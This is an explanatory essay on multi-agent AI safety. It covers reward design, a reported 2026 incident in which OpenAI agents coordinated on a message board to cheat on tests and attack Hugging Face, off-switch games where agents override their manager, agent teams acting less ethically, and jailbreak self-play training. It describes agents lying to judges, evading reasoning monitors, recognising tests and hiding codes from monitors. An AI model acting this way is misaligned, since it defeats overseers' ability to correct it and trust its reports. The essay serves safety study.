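Whether agents contribute to a shared task depends on how the developer divides the reward. Suppose ten agents work on a project with a shared reward of 1 for success. Each can make an effort that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points but reduces its own reward by 0.03, perhaps through a penalty for the text it produces. If the agents split the shared reward equally, an agent's effort adds only 0.01 to its share on average. It therefore does better by free-riding (leaving the work to others), even though its effort would add 0.1 on average to the shared reward.

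Giving every agent the full reward removes this incentive, because effort then adds 0.1 to an agent's reward and subtracts 0.03. It also brings back the credit assignment problem. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution might solve that, but somebody has to judge the contributions, and agents can learn to influence the judge.

Suppose agent A finds a bug, agent B tidies the code, and an AI judge divides the reward between them. A fair split would give A 0.7 and B 0.3, but B could claim that it found the bug. If the judge accepts the claim half the time, giving B 0.7, and gives it nothing the other half, B earns 0.35 on average. Lying earns B more than honesty unless the judge catches it at least 57% of the time. A second judge may catch more lies, but Anderson warns that as long as false claims bring high rewards, training will also favour subtler ones.

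In July, METR saw most agents share what they found with no clear benefit to themselves, and explicit trades were rare. It saw no agents free-riding by working only on their own tasks while urging others to do research that helped everyone. Training on shared rewards could explain this, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it divides rewards among agents. METR also warns that the AI it used for the analysis tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

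### How bad behaviour spreads

Copies of an agent can go wrong together, which makes rare failures more dangerous. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the rules on a given day. If they fail independently, about 10 break the rules each day, and almost never more than 25. If they all respond to the same trigger, none of them break the rules on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 do on the remaining day. The average is the same, but a company that could contain 25 misbehaving agents might not be able to contain 1,000.

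Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents could pass bad ideas or behaviour to one another, or many agents could meet the same trigger in a system they share, such as a laboratory's main store of code. In both cases, agents that behave well in most situations can still go wrong together in a particular one, even without a hidden long-term goal.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent copied an idea or came up with it independently, because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. On 9 July, for example, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the message board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent also came up with mailboxes, apparently without having seen the first. METR did not find an agent that had clearly copied the idea until the following day. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have concluded too early that the idea was spreading.

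Two studies from 2026 looked directly at how ideas spread between agents. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the spread of misaligned ideas and found that the risk is easy to reduce at present. He adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread through a real swarm. Weckbecker and colleagues studied spread through subliminal associations, in which harmless-looking text nudges a model towards an unrelated idea. This would be much harder for filters and monitors to catch, because the messages contain nothing obviously wrong.

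Anderson also predicts that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent is more likely to look for help with something it can't do alone. As that reasoning suggests, the agents that sought help in July were mostly stuck, but the group never moved on from trying to pass its tests. Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

### Was it the model or the group?

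One explanation is that the individual models were already inclined to break the rules, and the board mainly gave them better ways to do it. Two of the four causes that OpenAI identifies, cheating for reward and persisting with impossible tasks, don't require other agents. The tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up only 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Cheating of this kind had also been increasing in one of the training runs behind the main model.

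Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group made the individual failures worse. Agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, which seems to have helped the behaviour spread. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. But he acknowledges that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' participation might have been an excuse for what they were doing anyway.

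This selection effect makes one of the most alarming figures hard to interpret. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Those agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they weren't a random sample, so we can't infer from the figure what an agent that was working honestly would have done if it had come across the board.

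The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, and the models were set up to refuse such work less often. The monitors that read agents' reasoning didn't run on these tests. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, which made them more likely to join the board. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The setting therefore had a very large effect on whether the models acted on whatever they had learned from teamwork.

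An experiment could separate the explanations. A developer would take one model and train two versions of it on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power, one version alone and the other in teams with a shared reward. Each version would then attempt a mixture of solvable and impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. A random half of the agents would work alone, and the other half would have a message board on which scripted peers suggested cheating. These invented figures show the share of agents that would break the rules if only one explanation were true:

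| Explanation | Trained alone, tested alone | Trained alone, tested with board | Trained in teams, tested alone | Trained in teams, tested with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The individual model is at fault | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A group makes any model worse | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Team training teaches deference | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The real result would probably be a mixture. The effect of team training on deference is the rise in rule-breaking that the board causes in the team-trained version, minus the rise it causes in the other version. If the board raised rule-breaking from 10% to 35% in the team-trained version and from 10% to 20% in the other, the effect would be 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points.

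Some agents should also get the same suggestions in an anonymous document instead of in messages from peers. If they cheated just as often, the usefulness of the information would explain the behaviour better than deference to peers. The peers should be scripted because agents that talk to one another influence one another. 1,000 agents on a single live board would be closer to one observation than to 1,000.

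Outsiders can't run this experiment on the model that caused most of the trouble. OpenAI has deactivated it, encrypted its weights and closed it to research, and METR's investigators were never able to question it. Researchers could use an open model instead, but it would have to be capable enough to cheat on hard tasks and use what other agents told it.

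## Do safety methods built for a single agent carry over?

Most standard safety techniques still do something useful for the agent they apply to in multi-agent training, so Ngo's third claim, that they won't work there, is too strong. But a developer can no longer assume that a group is safe because each member is, and in some training environments it is unclear what behaviour the developer should reward.

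### Rewards that depend on the other agents

Ngo points out in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that most safety approaches rely on a safe reward function. He cites a 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues arguing that rewards affect behaviour in complicated and unpredictable ways in open-ended environments, where new challenges keep appearing. With several agents, much of what each one learns may have little to do with the task and a lot to do with beating or helping the others. Box surfing in hide-and-seek is one example.

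The same reward can even encourage opposite behaviour at different times. Suppose agents trade with one another, and a lie earns 5 points if the other agent believes it. The developer's monitor catches 30% of lies and deducts 10 points for each, so the average penalty is 3 points per lie. While agents believe half of the lies they hear, a lie earns only 2.5 points on average before the penalty, so training favours honesty. But as lies become rare, agents have less reason to check what they hear. Once they would believe 80% of lies, a lie earns 4 points on average before the penalty, and training starts to favour lying even though the developer hasn't changed the reward.

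A developer who anticipates this can raise the penalty. If it is above about 17 points, an agent gains nothing overall by lying, even when the other agents believe every lie. Reward design therefore still works for behaviour that the developer can name in advance and detect often enough. It works less well for behaviour nobody has thought of, which adapting opponents are good at producing.

### What a person can still judge

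Developers also train models by having people compare two answers and reinforcing the kind they prefer. Ngo objects that a simulated world may contain no task like the ones we want AI to do, so it's unclear what would count as good behaviour there. In a game of hide-and-seek, locking away the ramps is good play for a hider, but a warehouse robot that locked away equipment its colleagues needed would be sabotaging them. A judge who watches only the game can't tell whether the agent is learning to do this just in the game or in other settings too.

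Some behaviour is easier to judge in any environment. People can check whether an agent tells its overseers the truth, stops when told to and uses only permitted channels. In a simulation, they can also compare its claims with the simulator's records, as Li and colleagues did with the vending-machine emails.

It is harder to judge how agents treat one another than how they treat people. A commenter on Ngo's post argued that we have a clear idea of what counts as harmfully manipulating a person, but that agents may manipulate each other in ways we don't know how to detect.

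Ngo's objection applies less to current language models than to the agents he imagined, because many of the multi-agent tasks given to current models, such as writing software or searching for information, are things people want done. The volume of material is a bigger problem. Nobody could read all 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes.

### Why an agent might accept an off switch

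*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives a mathematical reason why an agent might choose to be corrigible, which means letting people correct it or shut it down. The agent wants whatever its user wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the user to either approve the action or switch it off.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user always decides correctly, waiting for the user's decision is worth 6 on average, because the user allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The agent therefore prefers to wait.

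Real users make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, use a number $\beta$ for how error-prone the user is, and assume that the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the agent prefers to wait, or is at least indifferent, exactly when

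$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and +0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself. A less reliable user narrows the range.

### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied some special cases, such as an attacker and a defender, in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, two agents answer to one person, choose simultaneously and can't communicate. They know each other's beliefs and want the same result as the person, but they may disagree about which actions will produce it. The group counts as corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to wait, and if no equilibrium includes an agent that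 would rather act or switch off than wait.

In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a manager who can block either. If both run, the firm splits its budget, and the combined value is

$$f(u_1, u_2) = 0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the campaigns if each runs alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would wait for the manager if the other were switched off.

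The table gives the value that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents start by waiting. Agent 1 expects a payoff of 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 if it launched its campaign without asking, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects −0.10, but it would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, so they have reached an equilibrium in which both override the manager, even though both expect a worse result than when they were waiting.

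Each agent launches its own campaign instead of waiting, because the manager sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The important quantity is how much an agent's action adds to what the other agent is already doing. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 adds

$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2 = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$$

Agent 1 expects this to be worth 0.192 + 0.192 = 0.384. The variance of $z$ is 0.32 if the two values are independent, so the limit for waiting is 0.32 / 2 = 0.16. Agent 1 acts because 0.384 is well above this limit. If the combined value were $u_1 + u_2$, then $z$ would equal $u_1$, and the other agent would make no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group in that case. But a small departure from this sum can break the result. If running both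 campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure with many other ways of combining the values. But their definition is strict, because one bad equilibrium makes a group incorrigible even if a good one also exists. In an earlier version of the paper, they illustrate this with two nations' AI systems in a cyber crisis. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is more than one in three, so some reassurance might prevent the bad outcome.

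The theory of the off switch is fragile even with one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that an agent can stop being corrigible if the game repeats, the human is irrational, or asking for feedback lowers the payoff. The agents in this theory accept an off switch only because they calculate that it leads to better results. A language model that has learned to ask permission may not make this calculation, so the proof doesn't show that two such models would override their user.

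An agent may be safer if it ranks obedience above success at its task, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation even if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, and the proof covers agents that create other agents. An advertising agent with this ranking would wait for the manager no matter what it expected the other agent to do. But a developer would still have to train the ranking into a model accurately enough for the limit to be useful.

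### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same language model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to advise a client, for instance on how to increase a regional bank's profits. Each of these ten was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, a software team had to build a program. One program recommended news articles, and misinformation attracted more views. The other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

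With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more for the business on average than single agents did, but scored lower on ethics. For the consultancy, another model graded the proposals against the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals. In a blind test, people who rated 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1 gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

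Dividing up the work seems to be one cause. A consultancy agent that only made financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. Some agents did object, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Review didn't help much either. In one run, a programming agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may assume ethics is somebody else's job.

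The results depended heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the model improved by the same amount alone and in teams, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, though one had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

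The agents' weights were fixed, so the study doesn't show what training in a team would do. It does show that good behaviour in one agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a team. But in two of the three settings, a better individual model seems to have been enough to nearly close the gap, which counts against Ngo's claim.

### Which groups to test

A developer can't test every possible group. Ten different models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before anyone varies the roles, instructions or messaging tools. A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and many colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, gives some idea of what to look for. It describes three ways a group can fail:

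- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal get in one another's way.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even when cooperating would benefit all of them.
- Collusion: agents cooperate in a way that people don't want, for example by fixing prices.

The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hide information or lack it, and they may be unable to make promises that others can trust. Small errors may spread through a network, or agents may react to one another in a feedback loop. Training or competition may favour harmful traits. A group may develop goals or abilities that no member has, and the connections between agents may give attackers new ways in.

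Recent system cards cover only some of this. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a score for a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and its card for Opus 5.5 has results for groups of up to 100 agents. Both measure how well the groups perform their tasks. Anthropic also describes safety tests for Opus 5.5, such as whether it refuses malicious requests and resists instructions that attackers plant in what it reads. The alignment tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) include whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. A model could do well on these tests and still approve a teammate's harmful plan, as the reviewer in Shen and colleagues' study did.

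A group of agents may also be better than a single agent at recognising a test, because only one of them has to notice if it can message the others. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did.

### Rules for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that developers may never have a single AGI to test, because general intelligence could first appear in a "patchwork" of narrower agents that trade services. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. Such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, so the paper suggests watching for groups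 of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no single member could.

Their proposal is to confine the agents to a controlled market with four layers of protection:

- The market's own rules limit contact with the outside world, keep a permanent record of transactions, tie each agent to a legal owner and slow or stop trading when something looks wrong.
- Each agent has to meet minimum safety standards before it can take part.
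- Human overseers and automatic monitors watch for new kinds of failure.
- Laws and insurance make somebody responsible for the damage.

An agent might also have to pay a deposit before taking on important work, and lose it if an overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If cheating would earn 100 and the overseer catches a fifth of cheats, the deposit has to be above 500 to make cheating unprofitable on average. As with the penalty for lying, the difficulty is that somebody has to know how often the overseer catches cheats.

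Tomašev and colleagues think such a market could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because transactions between agents are easier to inspect than reasoning inside a neural network. This advantage applies only to activity that goes through the market. A record of official transactions would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to it is a possible way out. People might not be able to check actions fast enough, and safety checks could make careful agents more expensive than careless ones.

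### Technical problem or governance problem?

Rules of this kind look more like regulation than machine learning. The commenter who told Ngo that claims 5 to 8 were about governance made a similar distinction, defining AI alignment as ensuring that an AI system isn't working against its own operator. By that definition, conflict between well-aligned systems isn't an alignment problem, even if it turns out to be a more important one. The commenter compared this to biological weapons, which could prove more dangerous than AI without becoming part of AI research.

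In his reply, Ngo mentioned threats and the difficulty of trusting 1,000 copies. A developer may be confident that a system behaves safely in almost every situation, but someone who threatens it will choose an extreme one. Ngo still accepted much of the objection and reworded his post. He also said his sixth claim, about AGIs working as collectives, probably shouldn't change alignment research very much.

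The objection doesn't apply to the third claim, which is about training. It may also be more useful to ask who controls the agents than how many there are. A developer that supplies every agent in a team can retrain the model or reorganise the team, which makes the problem largely technical. If the agents belong to competing companies, no developer can fix the whole system alone, so some shared rules are necessary.

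### Which methods survive

Tomašev and colleagues keep single-agent methods as one of their four layers. Some need no change. A proof checker or a set of software tests works the same way whether one agent or 10,000 produced the work, though it covers only what its designers chose to check. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also remains useful, because a team can't carry out a harmful request if every member refuses.

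Other methods carry over but need additions. To shut down an agent, an operator also has to find and stop every task that it has passed to other agents. A sandbox has to block communication through shared services as well as direct access to the internet. Instruction-following training has to teach a model whose instructions to follow, because another agent's request may look much like a user's.

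Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, still applies to each agent. If the agents are copies of one model, the same tools should work on all of them. But a plan may be spread across several agents, with none of them holding enough of it to look suspicious. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning could miss such a plan for the same reason, so they need to read the messages between agents too. These monitors are also becoming less reliable for individual agents. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

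## Can multi-agent training make AI safer?

Ngo's fourth claim is the hopeful one, that multi-agent training makes important new safety techniques possible. When he made it, most of these techniques were ideas about how to design a simulated world. He collected his own ideas in the series *Shaping safer goals* and called them "speculative brainstorming". Researchers have since tried narrower ideas on language models. Some of these clearly help, but less than people sometimes claim.

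### Paying agents to obey

If long multi-agent training gives an agent bad motives, a developer would want to correct them during training. But it is hard to define good behaviour in a simulated world whose tasks nobody cares about. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo suggests rewarding obedience instead. Humans, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulation, and the agent would receive a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying.

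The instructions should often go against what the agent already wants. An agent that has learned to hoard food would gather it without being told, so an order to gather food teaches it nothing about obedience. It can learn to obey from an order to give food away, because hoarding and obeying then lead to different rewards. Ngo adds that the orders don't have to resemble anything people want done in the real world. Some could even be things we would hate to see done there, since the aim is for obedience to outrank every other motive. He uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

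He also wants the orders to come clearly and directly from humans. He thinks evolution never gave people a direct desire to spread their genes because the concept was too abstract for our motivational systems to acquire. An AI might more easily acquire a desire to follow a plain order from a person.

Readers raised two kinds of objection. The first was that agents would learn the form of a command without its meaning. If a program tells agents to jump and rewards those that stay off the ground longest, they may climb trees or leap off cliffs. If agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust any order that doesn't exactly match the format of human orders, and might ignore a real person who phrased one differently.

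The other objection was based on Ngo's own story of the hoarding chief executive. An agent that already wants resources needs only one more inference to see that obeying humans helps it get them. It would obey throughout training and stop when obedience no longer helped it get resources. Ngo replied that obedience training could start much earlier than the chief executive's training did, and that orders can work against an agent's motives in a way that a chief executive's job can't. He accepted that the concern remained.

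Orders that go against an agent's motives probably work better when those motives are simple than when they are long-term. Suppose an agent loses 5 points for giving away food and gains 20 for obeying an order to do so. An agent that values obedience will obey, but so will one that only wants points, and so will one that wants food in the long run and expects its developers to retrain it if it refuses. All three earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them. Giving such orders early in training helps if the agent learns to obey before it can reason about its developers in this way.

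### Planners and workers

Ngo also proposed building obedience into the structure of the game. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker earns the same reward but never sees the instructions, only short commands and feedback from the planner. The goal changes partway through an episode, so the worker has a reason to keep listening. Each worker also trains with many planners, so it doesn't just learn to suit one of them. Over a wide enough range of tasks, pursuing any other goal, such as gathering resources, should sometimes earn the worker less reward than following the planner.

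The idea borrows from theories of altruism, which can evolve when cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. Ngo suspects that humans would have become more altruistic if our ancestors had been able to look into one another's brains, because they could have recognised reliable partners more easily. A developer can arrange conditions like these in a simulation.

He worried most that workers would learn to obey other artificial agents but not people, who are very different. He suggested including some tasks with real humans, but expected human oversight to be too expensive for more than a small share of the training. A reader pointed out that nothing would keep the planner's commands in English. Another language model could penalise messages that don't look like English, but a planner could still hide a code in the first letter of each word.

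Language-model developers have since built something similar, orchestrators and subagents, for practical reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took orders from peers that had no authority over them, and training as subagents may be part of the reason. If so, their obedience did carry over to new situations, but they obeyed whoever gave the orders. To prevent this, a planner-and-worker game would have to include impostors whose commands the worker should refuse, and that brings back the "bring food" problem.

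### From competitive worlds to safer ones

Another of Ngo's proposals accepts that competition is dangerous and uses it only at the start. He ranks four kinds of training, from the safest, which he thinks is also the hardest way to reach AGI, to the easiest and most dangerous:

1. training a language model to answer questions correctly
2. reinforcement learning on limited tasks such as games
3. long reinforcement learning on general tasks in a large simulation
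4. reinforcement learning in competition with other agents.

A developer would begin with the fourth and move up the list each time the agent reached a certain level of ability. This makes sense only if the safer kinds of training are hard mainly at the start. Ngo gives the example of Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two, yet wrote 12 books and earned a degree in four years. He thinks she could learn from so little sensory input because evolution had already shaped her brain. An agent that competition had made fairly intelligent might likewise keep learning from text alone.

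The agent must also lose its competitive motives. Ngo was very unsure that it would, and suggested finding the part of the network that pursues goals and removing it before the next stage. The agent would then develop new and, he hoped, tamer motives. His argument about the chief executive implies that the later stages would also have to be long.

One reader doubted that answering questions is so safe, because a system that can write a good advertising slogan needs a model of human psychology and perhaps the ability to plan for profit. Another reader thought the differences in risk were too small to matter, like choosing between a 99.6% and a 99.9% chance of disaster.

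Language models have removed most of the reason for this plan, because they gained their initial abilities by predicting text, without any competition. Finishing training in a safe environment could still be useful to a developer who does use competition. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic took the simpler course of leaving out the suspect training.

### Learning the rules of a group

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo's central example of a new technique is work by Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and others on how agents learn the norms of a group. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and usually enforce. An agent that trains alone can follow a written rule, but it never sees anyone punished for breaking one. An agent that trains with others could learn the more general skill of working out which rules apply in a given setting. For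 example, an agent joining a software team might notice that reviewers reject untested code and start writing tests without being told to.

A group sets its own norms, and those norms can be harmful. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had norms of their own, which helped them cheat in a more organized way. An agent that is good at picking up norms is only as safe as the group it learns them from, so people have to be among those who set and enforce the rules.

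Ngo also mentions assistance games, a concept from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in which the AI has to discover what a human player wants. The off-switch game is a simple case. Advantage Alignment trained models to return favours without letting greedy partners exploit them, a tested example of good conduct that an agent could hardly learn alone.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

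A more immediate problem is that people can trick language models into giving harmful answers. Developers usually collect successful tricks, train the model to resist them and then look for new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, made this a continuous game called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides:

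1. The attacker receives a request, which may be harmful or harmless. It rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. Training updates the shared network from both roles.

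The defender's score has two parts. It gains points for a harmless response and loses points for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for doing the opposite. If each part is worth 1 point, a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 + 1 = 2, refusing that request earns 1 − 1 = 0, and giving a harmful answer to a harmful request earns −2. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score. Without harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing everything.

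Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of this game. A reward model gives a score $r$ of −1 to any unsafe answer and a score between 0 and 1 to any safe one, including a refusal. The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, the defender's policy $\pi_D$ produces an answer $y_D$, and they play for

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

which means that the attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible and the defender tries to make it as high as possible. The theorem is that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

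To prove this, suppose that at an equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score at −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the score must already be −1. But the defender could then raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

### How far the guarantee reaches

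In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Natasha Jaques said that this line of work can produce "a provably safe LLM". Jaques, who helped to supervise Self-RedTeam, argues that current safety training treats the user as a fixed environment, when users adapt to the model. This describes the problem well, but the proof covers much less than "provably safe" suggests.

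The guarantee describes an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training will reach one. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that model misjudges. The proof also assumes the attacker can send any prompt, because it relies on the attacker switching to whichever one works. A real attacker is a neural network that produces only a small fraction of possible prompts. The actual training adds rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the meaning of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these as limits on what the players may do, in which case the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits.

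*MAGIC* (2026), which describes a rival method, identifies another gap. If the defender chooses its answers partly at random, the theorem guarantees only that they are safe on average. A defender that gave a perfect answer (+1) to some prompt half the time and a harmful one (−1) the other half would average 0 and satisfy the condition. The paper claims a stronger theorem for its own game: at equilibrium, every answer the defender might give is safe.

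In practice, Self-RedTeam made models considerably safer, but not completely safe. These are the success rates of two kinds of attack on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after the training. WildJailbreak is a fixed collection of disguised harmful requests, and X-Teaming is a program that plans an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after |
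|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 86.6% | 53.9% | 88% | 62% |
| 7 billion weights | 86.4% | 48.9% | 88% | 80% |
| 14 billion weights | 74.2% | 37.2% | 76% | 66% |

The improvement of "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract seems to refer to a Llama model whose rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests, the easiest case, fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Training against an opponent that also learns seems to have helped. When the researchers instead trained the largest Qwen model on a fixed set of attacks, with the same extra training to keep its conversation fluent, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play. An adapting defender also improved the attacker. Against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

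In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) disagree with two parts of this design. They think the players shouldn't share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. They also think the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their game, the attacker is rewarded only for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one deflected, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. They report a defender that is more helpful and harder to attack. But the Self-RedTeam proof depends on a zero-sum game, so it doesn't apply to this one.

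### Training a model with an adviser

Safety training can also pair two models. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to work together, a method they call WaltzRL. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or fine. If the draft isn't fine, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises its answer. Both agents stay in use after training, so an attacker has to get past both.

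The conversation agent's reward, $R_c$, is 1 if its answer is safe and isn't an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward depends on how much its advice improves the answer:

$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_c(\text{revised answer}) - R_c(\text{first answer})$$

$$R_f = \alpha\, R_{\text{improve}} R_{\text{label}} + \lambda R_{\text{label}} + \gamma R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the labels match those of a judge model and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards output that a program can read, and $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Advice that turns an unsafe answer into a safe one has an improvement of 1 − 0 = 1, but it counts only if the feedback agent also labelled the first answer correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed this condition, the labels became less accurate. Oddly, the condition also removes the penalty for advice that spoils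 a good answer. Such advice has an improvement of −1, but it always comes with a wrong label, so the product is 0 and the agent loses only its label reward.

Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation agent is frozen while the feedback agent learns to label answers. In the second, both learn together, with $\lambda$ set to 0 so that the feedback agent no longer earns a separate reward for its labels. Most first answers are fine by then, so if it kept that reward, it might learn to label every answer as fine.

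The table shows how often attacks produced an unsafe answer, averaged over three sets of test prompts, and how often the system refused harmless requests, averaged over two sets.

| System | Unsafe answers | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a filter that blocks unsafe answers | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model after reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 8.6% |
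| The same, with the filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two agents without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, both agents trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

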